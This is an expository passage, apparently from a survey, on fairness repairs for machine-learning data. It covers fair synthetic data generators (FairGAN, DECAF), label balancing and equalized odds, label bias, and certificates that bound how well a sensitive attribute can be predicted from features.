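An organisation can also publish artificial records instead of editing real ones. FairGAN is an early method for making such data fair. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, is trained to produce records that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. FairGAN adds another discriminator that predicts a record's group from its features and label, and the generator is also trained to make those predictions fail.

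Xu and colleagues distinguish data fairness, which means no label gap in the generated records, from classification fairness, which means no gap in the predictions that a classifier trained on those records makes about real people. They compare FairGAN with a naive method that imitates the real features and labels but assigns each record's sex at random. The figures below are for the Adult data and a linear classifier that does not receive sex as an input.

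| Training data | Label gap in training data (points) | Classifier's gap on synthetic records (points) | Classifier's gap on real people (points) | Accuracy on real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 19.9 | – | 17.8 | 84.7% |
| Naive synthetic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 83.4% |
| FairGAN | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 82.2% |

The naive data has by far the smallest label gap, yet a classifier trained on it is almost as unfair to real people as one trained without any repair. Testing on synthetic records would completely hide this unfairness. An attribute-blind classifier still learns the original relation between features and income, as it does when noise hides the recorded attribute.

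FairGAN did much better, but its results varied. The standard deviation across five synthetic datasets was 4.2 points for the linear classifier, and a decision tree had an average gap of 7.5 points.

The reasoning behind FairGAN does not fully explain its success on Adult. Xu and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on features unrelated to sex will treat real men and women equally. But the repaired exam marks were also unrelated to sex, and the classifier trained on them accepted men at a rate 38 points higher than women when given real marks. One possible explanation for FairGAN's success is that its generated labels depend less on the features that differ most between men and women.

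### When synthetic data is fair to real people

van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, build the deployment population into the definition. Synthetic data counts as fair, relative to a given population, if the best predictor trained on it meets the chosen fairness criterion when used on that population. They point out that any dataset can become fair relative to itself if someone randomises or removes the sensitive attribute.

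The generator follows a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each column has its own network, which produces it from its direct causes. To cut an arrow, the generator replaces the cause with an unrelated value when it produces the affected column.

For statistical parity, every feature in the label's Markov boundary in the synthetic data must be unrelated to the sensitive attribute in the real population. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that contains all the information in the data about the label. If a feature in it is related to the sensitive attribute, the generator removes the direct connection between that feature and the label.

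Suppose loan approval depends on sex, occupation and savings, and that men and women have different occupations but the same distribution of savings. The generator cuts the arrows from sex and occupation to approval. The best predictor of the synthetic labels then uses only savings, so it accepts the same share of real men and real women at any threshold. The lender doesn't have to repair applicants' records or ask for their sex.

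Whether the repair holds on real data depends on which arrow is cut. Cutting the arrow from sex to occupation would also break the path from sex to approval in the synthetic data. But the predictor would still use occupation, and real men and women would still have different occupations, so the approval gap would return.

Making the cut in the right place is a form of relabelling. If approval affects no other column, the generator keeps the real distribution of features and groups and changes only how it produces the labels. DECAF's guarantee therefore fits Zhang and colleagues' corollary. The corollary requires checking the label gap and the error bias after training, but DECAF's condition goes further by ensuring in advance that the best predictor has no gap. However, the predictor can no longer use any information occupation provides about creditworthiness.

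The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The generator has learned the real distribution.
- The graph is right about which features are related to the sensitive attribute.
- The graph leaves out no common causes, though van Breugel and colleagues say the method can be extended to some such cases.
- Users train something close to the best predictor, which requires a flexible model and enough synthetic data.

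The last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a person's neighbourhood depends on both sex and savings. The best predictor ignores neighbourhood because it already has savings, but a cruder model may use both and bring back a gap between the sexes.

In tests on Adult, van Breugel and colleagues trained neural networks on each kind of data and averaged the results of ten runs. They measured predictive quality by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with a positive label above a random person with a negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original data gave a parity gap of 18.0 points and an AUC of 0.81. FairGAN gave 9.7 points and 0.77, and DECAF with the cuts for statistical parity gave 0.1 points and 0.67.

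### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) tested whether the cuts work in other generators, using nine from three families and 2,520 runs. Marginals-based generators reproduce the joint counts of selected pairs of columns, causal GANs work like DECAF, and causal diffusion models learn to turn random noise into records step by step. All the gaps were measured on predictions about real people whose data was not used to train the generators. The table shows the effect of the cuts meant to give statistical parity.

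| Generators | Adult: gap (points) | Adult: AUC | COMPAS: gap (points) | COMPAS: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based | 21.0 → 10.3 | 0.79 → 0.64 | 23.4 → 16.8 | 0.66 → 0.63 |
| Causal GAN | 16.4 → 1.8 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 25.4 → 16.0 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Causal diffusion | 15.9 → 2.5 | 0.81 → 0.49 | 21.8 → 13.7 | 0.65 → 0.52 |

The cuts narrowed the gap in every family on both datasets, and Golob and colleagues single out causal diffusion as the fairest. But after the cuts, its classifiers had an AUC of about 0.5, so they could not tell high earners from low earners. A classifier with no predictive power will usually treat groups alike. Golob and colleagues excluded runs in which the classifier was close to guessing before the cut, but kept runs in which the cut made it close to guessing.

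A milder version of the cuts lets the attribute affect the label through factors the user considers legitimate, such as education. With this version, causal diffusion gave a gap of 3.9 points and an AUC of 0.62 on Adult, a more useful result.

The remaining gaps on COMPAS, the Florida re-offending data, are far from the zero that the theory predicts. The hand-drawn causal graph may be wrong. For the marginals-based generators, another likely reason is that Golob and colleagues require only that no path connect the sensitive attribute to the label in the synthetic data. A generator can meet this requirement by breaking the path between the attribute and a feature, which does not protect real people.

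Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, studied the opposite order, generating synthetic data with differential privacy and then applying a standard fairness repair. They used four datasets, repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, and tested on real records. Reweighting reduced the statistical parity gap moderately, with some loss of accuracy. A feature repair called the disparate impact remover made almost no difference, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute to their data preparation not meeting the method's assumptions. Adjusting the trained classifier's predictions tended to give the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but this method had an advantage because Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned the adjustments on real, unrepaired records in their main experiments.

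Golob and colleagues tested their own cuts on the same benchmark, using a marginals-based generator. At a privacy level of ε = 10, they found these gaps on real people:

| Repair | Adult (points) | COMPAS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 19.0 |
| Reweighting | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Disparate impact remover | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| Cuts in the generator, for statistical parity | 0.6 | 14.8 |
| Adjusting predictions for equalized odds | 1.5 | 2.3 |

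Reweighting halved the gap on COMPAS and slightly widened it on Adult, although the weights remove the label gap in both datasets. The exact figures matter little, because nearly all the classifiers were about as accurate as one that always predicts the more common label.

Golob and colleagues argue for cutting inside the generator mainly on practical grounds. A publisher never meets most of the people who use its data, and they can drop or alter any later repair, whereas the cut is part of the table. But the cut protects predictions of only one label. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) makes this point about judging synthetic data by a single task, because data that is fair for predicting loan approval is not guaranteed to be fair for predicting income.

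*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) treats reliable testing as crucial because fair training data does not guarantee an unbiased model. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) warns that debiased training data can make a model look fair even though the world it is used in is still biased. Users who have only the synthetic table cannot check for this, because the test requires the features and groups of real people.

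## Does label independence say anything about equalized odds?

Balanced labels do not guarantee equalized odds, and a classifier can satisfy equalized odds without them. For example, a perfect classifier has an equalized odds gap of zero whatever the label gap is. But when labels are balanced, any classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies statistical parity. Some combinations of fairness criteria are also possible only when labels are balanced.

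### Parity and odds when label rates are equal

If a group's label rate is p, its acceptance rate is

p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the group's true and false positive rates. When two groups have the same p, the difference between their acceptance rates is

p · (difference in TPR) + (1 − p) · (difference in FPR).

This is a weighted average of the two differences, so it can't exceed the larger one. With balanced labels, the statistical parity gap is therefore at most the equalized odds gap. The two gaps can be equal. Among the 200 people in the earlier example with degrees, the true positive rates are 60% and 100% and the false positive rates are 0% and 40%, so both gaps are 40 points.

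The reverse does not hold, because the two differences can cancel out. Suppose half of each group has positive labels:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Group two | 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

The label gap and the statistical parity gap are both zero, but the equalized odds gap is 30 points. In group two, the classifier accepts the right number of people but is often wrong about which people to accept.

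This pattern is general. If two groups have the same label rate and the same acceptance rate, then

TPR₁ − TPR₀ = (error rate₀ − error rate₁) / (2p),

and the difference in false positive rates has the opposite sign, with 1 − p in place of p. So once labels and acceptances are both balanced, equalized odds holds exactly when the classifier is equally accurate for both groups. Someone who checks only the label gap and the parity gap cannot detect a difference in accuracy.

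When the rate of positive labels differs between groups, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a statistical parity gap of (TPR − FPR) times that difference. It can satisfy both criteria only if it accepts people with positive and negative labels at the same rate, in which case its predictions give no information about the label.

### A bound without the label gap

Low error rates do control equalized odds. A group's error rate e is the sum of its false negatives, p · (1 − TPR), and its false positives, (1 − p) · FPR. Neither part can exceed the total, so

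1 − TPR ≤ e / p  and  FPR ≤ e / (1 − p).

Each group's true positive rate therefore lies between 1 − e/p and 1, and two groups' rates can differ by at most the larger of their values of e/p. The same reasoning limits the difference in false positive rates, which gives

equalized odds gap ≤ the largest value, over the groups, of e / min(p, 1 − p).

Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of the other have positive labels, and the classifier misclassifies 1% of each group. The equalized odds gap is then at most 5 percentage points, but the statistical parity gap is at least 58.

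The bound is weak when one label is rare. If 5% of a group have positive labels and the classifier is wrong about 2% of the group, all the mistakes could fall on people with positive labels. The true positive rate would then be 60%, compared with 100% in a group where the classifier makes no mistakes. This is an equalized odds gap of 40 points, and it can occur even if the labels are balanced across groups.

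### What equal label rates make possible

Two well-known impossibility results concern groups with different label rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores instead of decisions and set three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group,
- people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups,
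- people with negative labels have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal rates of positive labels or the features allow perfect prediction. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people with positive labels, and equal average scores across groups among people with negative labels. The last two are a version of equalized odds for scores.

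The proof takes a few lines. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its label rate p. Let y be the average score of people with positive labels and x that of people with negative labels. Then

(1 − p) · x + p · y = p.

If x and y are the same in both groups but the label rate p differs, each group gives a different line in x and y. The two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If p is also the same in both groups, the lines coincide and every point on the line is allowed.

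However, the two groups need not be at the same point. Suppose half of each group has positive labels, and the features reveal the label in group one but are useless in group two. The exact scores are 0% or 100% in group one and 50% for everyone in group two. These scores are calibrated and average 50% in both groups, but among people with positive labels they average 100% in group one and 50% in group two. Giving everyone a score of 50% would satisfy all three conditions, but it would discard everything the features reveal about group one. Kleinberg and colleagues use this kind of constant score to show that all three conditions can be met when label rates are equal, and they concede that it is not very informative.

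Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for decisions. Courts in the United States use risk scores to flag defendants who are likely to re-offend. Let PPV be the share of flagged defendants who do re-offend. Then in any group

FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · TPR.

If PPV and TPR are equal across groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants re-offended. If a score had a PPV of 60% and a TPR of 70% in both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants.

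If two groups have equal label rates, equal PPV and equal true positive rates, they also have equal false positive rates. But equal label rates alone don't make the other three equal. In the table above, PPV is 90% in group one and 60% in group two.

A repair that balances labels also removes the conflict only when equalized odds is measured on the repaired labels. After the repair of the ten job applicants' records, a classifier that reproduces the new labels has an equalized odds gap of zero on those labels. Of the applicants the employer originally hired, it accepts three of the four men and both women. Of those the employer rejected, it accepts one of the three women but not the one man, so the gap measured on the original decisions is 33 points.

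### FairBalance

*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) aims for equalized odds directly. It weights each record by the size of its group divided by the number of records in that group with the same label, which gives every group a weighted label rate of one half.

The argument starts from a property of logistic regression, a standard method that predicts probabilities. At the best fit, the weighted predictions add up to the weighted labels. Yu and colleagues assume that this holds within each group as well. Let y and x again be the average predictions for people with positive and negative labels. When the two labels have equal weight, the property becomes

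x + y = 1 in every group.

If y is higher in one group, x must be lower there by the same amount. So the average of the two differences, called the average odds difference, is zero.

But an average odds difference of zero doesn't imply equalized odds. In the table above, the true and false positive rates add up to 100% in both groups (90% + 10% and 60% + 40%), so the average difference is zero, yet each rate differs by 30 points between the groups. The average odds difference equals the statistical parity gap in a population where half of each group has positive labels. Reweighting by group and label doesn't change a fixed classifier's true and false positive rates, so FairBalance's guarantee is a form of parity on its own weighted data.

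Yu and colleagues also argue that equalized odds requires equal weighted label rates. If x and y are the same in every group, the property above implies that the weighted label rates are too. This is Kleinberg and colleagues' equation, with the same exception. A perfect predictor has x = 0 and y = 1 in every group, whatever the weights, so equal rates are necessary only for imperfect predictors.

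The guarantee has other limits:

- It assumes correct labels.
- It concerns average predicted probabilities on the training data, not decisions about new people.
- The property has to hold in each group. An unpenalised logistic regression ensures this if it has a separate input for each group, but not if it is attribute-blind.

Yu and colleagues tested logistic regressions on eight datasets, each split at random 30 times into training and test records. The table shows the median gap between the highest and lowest group true positive rates in the test records. Several datasets have four groups, such as combinations of sex and race.

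| Dataset | No repair (points) | Kamiran and Calders's weights (points) | FairBalance (points) | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19 | 17 | 8 | 85% | 81% |
| COMPAS | 23 | 11 | 7 | 67% | 66% |
| Bank marketing | 13 | 9 | 7 | 90% | 84% |
| German credit | 25 | 12 | 21 | 76% | 72% |
| Credit card default | 4 | 1 | 17 | 81% | 69% |

On the other three datasets, which are small, FairBalance changed the gap by at most 2 points.

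The credit card data shows that a classifier can meet the guarantee and still be far from equalized odds. FairBalance cut the average odds difference in predicted probabilities from 8 points to 1, as the theory predicts, but the gap between groups in the true positive rate of actual decisions grew from 4 points to 17. The gap was also 17 points on the training records, so overfitting is not the cause. A likely explanation is that balancing the labels moved many people's probabilities close to the threshold, where small differences between groups lead to different decisions.

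Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance because it always ranked first on the average odds difference in predicted probabilities, a measure they consider more comprehensive than the gap in true positive rates. The measure covers both kinds of error, but averaging them can hide a gap in one. Kamiran and Calders's weights ranked first on six of the eight datasets for the gap in average predictions among people with positive labels, and FairBalance ranked first on four.

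### When the recorded labels are wrong

Equalized odds compares predictions with recorded labels, which can be wrong more often for one group than for another. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) defines label bias as systematic errors of this kind in the labels used for both training and testing. If the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, testing will not reveal it.

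*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of their needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

Even seemingly factual labels can be biased. Kleinberg and colleagues define re-offending as a future arrest, which also depends on the police. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) cites research finding that Americans of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, although some states have imprisoned Black men on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate of white men.

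Balancing the labels is an attempt to undo such errors, but it can change too many labels, too few, or the wrong ones. Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In group one, 50 people are qualified, and those 50 have positive labels. In group two, an employer may have overlooked some qualified people. Someone balances the labels by changing negative labels in group two to positive until 50 are positive, and a classifier then reproduces the labels perfectly.

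| Qualified in group two | Positive labels before repair | Who gets a new positive label | True equalized odds gap before (points) | True equalized odds gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 overlooked, 10 unqualified | 25 | 17 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 of the 20 overlooked | 33 | 17 |
| 50 | 30 | 10 of the 20 overlooked, 10 unqualified | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 unqualified | 0 | 29 |

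After the repair, the label gap, the parity gap and the equalized odds gap measured on the repaired labels are zero in every row. The repair overcorrects in the first row, undercorrects in the second, and reaches the right total with the wrong people in the third, but it brings the classifier closer to the truth in all three. In the last row there was no bias to remove, and the repair creates a 29-point gap.

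The data can sometimes rule out the assumption behind balancing. Favier and colleagues assume that both groups have the same rate of positive true labels and that errors depend only on a person's true label and group. In one of their toy datasets, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. Random errors would have left some exceptions, so the men's labels must be right (unless all of them are reversed), and the men's true rate is 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so at least two thirds of all women whose true label is positive must have positive labels too. Since only 27% of women have positive labels, their true rate is at most 41%. The true rates therefore cannot be equal, and balancing these labels would overcorrect.

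### When balancing recovers the right classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when someone with biased data can still find the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. In their model, this best classifier accepts the same share of each group. The true label differs from its decision with the same probability η for everyone, so the true label rates are equal. Only the data on the disadvantaged group is biased, in one or both of these ways:

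- Under-representation: a record with a positive label stays in the data only with probability β.
- Label bias: a positive label becomes negative with probability ν.

Either bias can make an ordinarily trained classifier reject the whole group. Suppose two thirds of the people whom the best classifier accepts have positive labels, and two thirds of those positive records go missing. Of every nine records for these people, two positive and three negative ones remain, so the most accurate rule for the biased data rejects them all.

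Blum and Stangl prove that, under either bias alone, reweighting can recover the best classifier if the disadvantaged group's positive labels are weighted until its label rate matches the other group's. This result supports label balancing, but it assumes that the groups' true label rates are equal and that the errors are unrelated to people's features.

Reweighting fails when both biases are present and negative records can go missing too. In numbers adapted from one of their examples, a quarter of each group is qualified, and the features reveal who. The disadvantaged group has 1,000 people. All 250 qualified people are in the data, but 150 of them have negative labels. Only 150 of the 750 unqualified people are in the data. The group therefore has 100 positive labels among 400 records, or 25%, the same as in the other group, so reweighting changes nothing. But most of the group's qualified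 people have negative labels, so a classifier that knows the group rejects all of them. It accepts all qualified people in the other group, which makes the gap in true positive rates 100 points.

Blum and Stangl's main theorem covers this case. It requires the classifier to have equal true positive rates on the biased data, and leaves the data unchanged. Because the bias removes or flips positive labels at random, the remaining ones are a fair sample of the group's qualified people, so a classifier's true positive rate on them is correct. The classifier can no longer reject everyone in the disadvantaged group without also rejecting everyone in the other group, which would lower accuracy too much. In the example, the constraint recovers the perfect classifier as long as the disadvantaged group is less than 83% of the population. More generally, if that group is at most a third of the population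 and η is below one quarter, the constraint works for any amount of either bias short of removing a whole class of records or flipping every positive label.

Requiring full equalized odds would be a mistake here. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and half of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group have negative labels. In that group, a perfect classifier accepts 25 of every 75 people with negative labels. Its false positive rate is therefore 33%, compared with zero in the other group. An equalized odds constraint would exclude this classifier because of errors in the labels.

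Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let η vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half. For arbitrary data, they prove a similar result if the classifier can abstain on people whose scores are near one half. But in each case the target classifier must already have equal true positive rates on the true labels.

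Sharma and Deshpande also disagree with Blum and Stangl, who consider constraining the classifier to statistical parity inadequate for both label bias and under-representation. For label bias alone, Sharma and Deshpande are right that the constraint can work, because wrong labels do not change anyone's features and the best classifier still accepts equal shares of each group. Under their theorem, the constraint also allows recovery from under-representation, but this conflicts with an example in Blum and Stangl's paper. If half of each group is qualified but half of one group's qualified members are missing from the data, a perfect classifier accepts a third of that group's records and half of the other's. A parity constraint on this data rules out the perfect classifier, whereas reweighting the data restores the missing members' weight.

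Label bias may be more damaging in practice than under-representation. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping the disadvantaged group's positive labels harmed equal opportunity considerably more than under-representing the group did.

### Errors in both directions

Blum and Stangl's method relies on every recorded positive label being correct. If some negative labels have become positive, Sharma and Deshpande's more general formula applies:

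recorded TPR = c · TPR + (1 − c) · FPR,

where c is the share of the group's recorded positive labels that are correct. If c differs between groups, equal recorded rates no longer mean equal true rates.

Wang, Liu and Levy consider two identical groups, one with correct labels and one with labels flipped at random. They prove that if a single rule has equal recorded true positive rates in both groups, it must accept qualified and unqualified people equally often. Measured against correct labels, the rule has the same TPR and FPR in both groups, so by the formula its recorded true positive rates can match only if TPR equals FPR.

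In a test on the Adult dataset, 30% of women's labels were flipped and men's were left unchanged. Requiring equal true positive rates on these labels reduced accuracy from 80.4% to 73.0% for men and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women. Among men with negative labels, the share the classifier accepted rose from 47% to 84%.

The flips also raise the share of women recorded as having high incomes from 11% to about 35%. The share for men is 31%, so the label gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. A dataset can therefore come close to label independence because one group's labels have become less reliable.

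A classifier can have equal true positive rates on the recorded labels but unequal rates on the true labels, even when both groups have the same share of positives in each set of labels. In another of Wang, Liu and Levy's examples, half of each group's true labels and half of its recorded labels are positive, but a quarter of the second group's recorded labels are wrong. The most accurate single rule with equal true positive rates on the recorded labels has a rate of 50% in both groups. Measured against the true labels, its rates are 50% in the first group and 67% in the second.

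They propose estimating how often labels are wrong in each group and correcting both the training objective and the fairness constraint. The correction to the constraint wrongly assumes that the classifier's predictions carry no information about the true label beyond what the recorded label gives, even though the classifier also uses the features. If half of a group is qualified and 30% of the labels are wrong in each direction, a perfect classifier has true and false positive rates of 70% and 30% when measured against the recorded labels. The correction converts these to a true positive rate of 58%, whereas solving Sharma and Deshpande's formulas for the true rates gives the correct rate of 100%.

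Any such correction needs the error rates, which usually cannot be determined from biased records alone. Favier and colleagues prove that a dataset consistent with one pattern of label bias is generally consistent with many, each implying different thresholds for the two groups.

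## Is it enough to make the features independent of the sensitive attribute?

If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses only those features accepts both groups at the same rate. Its statistical parity gap is therefore zero, even if it makes many mistakes and the labels are biased. So feature independence, unlike label independence, is enough for statistical parity. But it doesn't ensure equalized odds, is hard to verify, and can greatly reduce accuracy.

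### A limit on every classifier's gap

The total variation distance d is the largest difference between two groups in the share of people whose features fall in any one set B:

d = max over sets B of |P(X∈B | A=1) − P(X∈B | A=0)|.

If the features take only a few values, d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares at each value. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

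Any classifier that uses only these features has a parity gap of at most d. It accepts people whose features fall in some set B, so its gap is the difference between the shares of each group that fall in B, and d is the largest such difference over all possible sets. The bound also holds for randomised classifiers, because they are mixtures of fixed rules.

The limit explains how large the gap could be in three earlier examples with balanced labels:

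| Example | Feature | Label gap | Total variation distance | Most accurate classifier's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten job applicants after relabelling | Job type | 0 | 60 points | 40 points |
| 200 people | Degree | 0 | 40 points | 40 points |
| Exam with balanced labels | Mark | 0 | 50 points | 50 points |

In cases like these, the classifier that accepts every feature value more common in group 1 than in group 0 always reaches the limit. For the job applicants, this classifier accepts everyone who applied for a board or healthcare job.

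The guarantee covers classifiers that use no features other than X. Adding the sensitive attribute to the features raises d to 1, and adding any other column can also raise it. An organisation that releases repaired data therefore cannot guarantee that a classifier trained on it will be fair if a user adds other columns, such as applicants' addresses.

### Predicting the attribute from the features

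Suppose someone treats a classifier's acceptances as guesses that people belong to group 1 and its rejections as guesses that they belong to group 0. The balanced error rate (BER) of these guesses is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

BER = ½ · [P(Ŷ=0 | A=1) + P(Ŷ=1 | A=0)] = ½ · (1 − gap),

where the gap is group 1's acceptance rate minus group 0's. A larger gap means better guesses. Since the largest possible gap is d, the lowest possible BER is (1 − d)/2. If the best possible rule for guessing people's sex has a BER of 0.45, for example, then d is 0.1 and no classifier's gap can exceed 10 points.

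This test comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They imagine an auditor who has to check an employer's algorithm without seeing it, and who tries to predict the protected attribute from the other features instead. Their version uses the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which compares the ratio of two groups' selection rates with 0.8. They prove that an algorithm can break this rule only if someone can predict the attribute with a BER of at most

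½ − β/8,

where β is the share of the minority that the algorithm selects.

The dependence on β makes a ratio harder to guarantee than a difference. Selection rates of 40% and 50% just meet the 80% rule, but rates of 10% and 20%, which also differ by 10 points, have a ratio of only 50%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a bad ratio is possible at any BER below one half. A firm that hires 1% of men and no women has a ratio of zero, although its decisions predict sex with a BER of 0.495, barely better than a coin flip.

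*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) proves the exact equation between the lowest BER and the total variation distance, and extends the ratio result from 80% to any threshold. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) had already proved the limit for differences, which is that every classifier's parity gap is at most 1 − 2·BER for the best guessing rule.

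Finding the best rule means deciding, for each feature value, which group is over-represented there, and small errors in the data can reverse such decisions. McNamara and colleagues therefore offer a second limit based on the conditional entropy H(A|X), which measures in bits how uncertain someone remains about the group after seeing the features:

parity gap ≤ 1 − H_b⁻¹(H(A|X)) / max(P(A=1), P(A=0)),

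where H_b⁻¹ converts an entropy back into a probability between 0 and ½. With two equal groups and an entropy of 0.99 bits, the limit is about 12 points. The formula is much weaker for unequal groups. If one group is 20% of the population, it allows a gap of 75 points even when the features reveal nothing about the group and the true limit is zero.

### Equalized odds needs a different condition

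The same reasoning applies among people who have the same label. Let d₁ be the total variation distance between the groups' features among people with positive labels, and d₀ the distance among people with negative labels. Then

equalized odds gap ≤ the larger of d₁ and d₀.

Both can be large when d is zero. Suppose half of each group has a degree and half has a positive label. In group one, the people with degrees are exactly those with positive labels, while in group two, degrees and labels are unrelated.

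| | Have a degree | Have a positive label | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Group two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rates are for a classifier that accepts everyone with a degree, which is the most accurate attribute-blind rule if the groups are the same size. The labels and the features are each independent of the group, but the equalized odds gap is 50 points. The repair would have to make the features and labels jointly independent of the group.

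Making d₁ and d₀ zero guarantees equalized odds for every classifier that uses only the features, but it conflicts with parity when the groups' label rates differ. In that case,

d = label gap × distance between the features of people with positive and negative labels.

So d can be zero as well only if the label gap is zero or the features reveal nothing about the label. *Fair Representation* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for seven notions of group fairness. Repaired features can exactly satisfy all seven when the known impossibility results do not apply, but can only approximately satisfy them otherwise.

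### Why a failed attempt to predict the attribute proves nothing

To use these limits, an auditor needs the lowest BER that any rule could achieve. The auditor can train a model, usually called an adversary, to predict the attribute, but this gives the BER of only one rule, and a better rule may exist. An adversary with a BER of 0.45 therefore proves only that d is at least 0.1, whereas a guarantee requires an upper bound on d.

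An adversary can fail completely even when the features reveal the sensitive attribute. Suppose each person's record contains two coin flips. Women's flips always match and men's never do, but each coin lands heads half the time in both groups. A logistic regression with the two flips as separate inputs gives everyone a 50% chance of being a woman, while a rule that checks whether the flips match identifies everyone's sex correctly. The total variation distance between the two groups is 0 for each flip and 1 for the pair.

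McNamara and colleagues point out that an organisation that cares only about accurate predictions has a perverse incentive to test its data with a weak adversary, which could make the data look fair.

### Repairing features one at a time

The common feature repair that keeps each person's rank within their group also fails on the coins. Feldman and colleagues give people at the same rank in different groups the same new value, taken from a "median" distribution between the groups' distributions. This removes all information about the group from a single feature, but when there are several features, they repair each one separately.

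Repairing each feature separately leaves the coins unchanged, because each coin already has the same distribution in both groups. Real data could have a milder form of the same problem. If working hours and experience rise together among men but not among women, the two features together still give information about sex after each has been repaired.

The prediction test nevertheless worked well in their experiments. They applied it to repaired and unrepaired versions of Adult, German credit data and a firefighters' promotion exam, and trained three types of classifier on each. The only data that passed the test and still produced a ratio below 0.8 lay very close to the threshold. But none of the classifiers was designed to discriminate, so the experiments did not test the worst case.

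del Barrio and colleagues avoid the problem by moving all of a person's features together. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It moves both groups to a distribution between them, called the Wasserstein barycenter. With real records, the groups usually have different sizes, so the method cannot pair each man with one woman. It instead splits each record into several weighted copies, which makes the two repaired distributions identical.

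A full repair can remove a lot of information, so users often prefer to move the features only part of the way, but this may achieve nothing. Suppose men's values are spread evenly between 10 and 11 and women's between −11 and −10. A repair has to cover more than 95% of the distance before the two ranges overlap. Until then, d stays at 1 and a classifier can separate the sexes perfectly.

del Barrio and colleagues propose a random repair instead. Each person gets fully repaired features with probability λ and keeps the original features otherwise, so that

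d ≤ 1 − λ.

With λ = 0.9, no classifier can have a gap above 10 percentage points. Its expected error rate is 90% of its error rate on fully repaired features plus 10% of its error rate on the original features. As with Calmon and colleagues' random changes, identical people may receive different features, and new applicants' features need the same repair.

### Learned representations and certificates

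Fair representation learning replaces a fixed repair with an encoder, a function learned from data that converts a person's features into new ones. The encoder is meant to hide the sensitive attribute while keeping as much other information as possible. McNamara and colleagues propose dividing the work between three parties. For example, a credit bureau might prepare the data, a bank might use it to make lending decisions, and a government authority might check the fairness guarantee. The credit bureau doesn't need the bank's loan records, because the limit on the parity gap doesn't involve labels. McNamara and colleagues prefer not to alter labels, because a bank has no incentive to predict altered labels well.

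Many methods train the encoder against an adversary that tries to recover the sensitive attribute. One is LAFTR, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018 together with parity bounds based on the best possible adversary. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, object that such methods then use a trained neural network in place of the best adversary, so nobody can calculate the bound. They set five requirements for a practical certificate:

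- It holds with high probability for the actual data, not just on average.
- It holds for a limited number of records.
- It assumes nothing about the distribution of the data.
- It assumes nothing about the models that users will train.
- It gives a useful number on real datasets.

Their method, FARE, meets these requirements by limiting what the encoder can produce. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same new features. A classifier can then only accept or reject whole cells, or randomise within them. The best adversary is easy to find because it guesses the over-represented group in each cell.

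The tree chooses its splits to minimise

(1 − γ) · Gini(Y) + γ · (½ − Gini(A)),

where Gini = 2p(1 − p) is largest when a cell contains an even mix. The first term favours cells whose members mostly have the same label, and the second favours cells with an even mix of groups. The user sets the balance with γ.

The certificate still has to account for sampling error. FARE uses separate sets of records to put confidence limits on the groups' overall shares, on their shares in each cell, and on how often each cell occurs. The three failure probabilities add up to at most 5%, so the resulting limit on d holds with 95% confidence. For equalized odds, Jovanović and colleagues apply the procedure separately to people with positive and negative labels.

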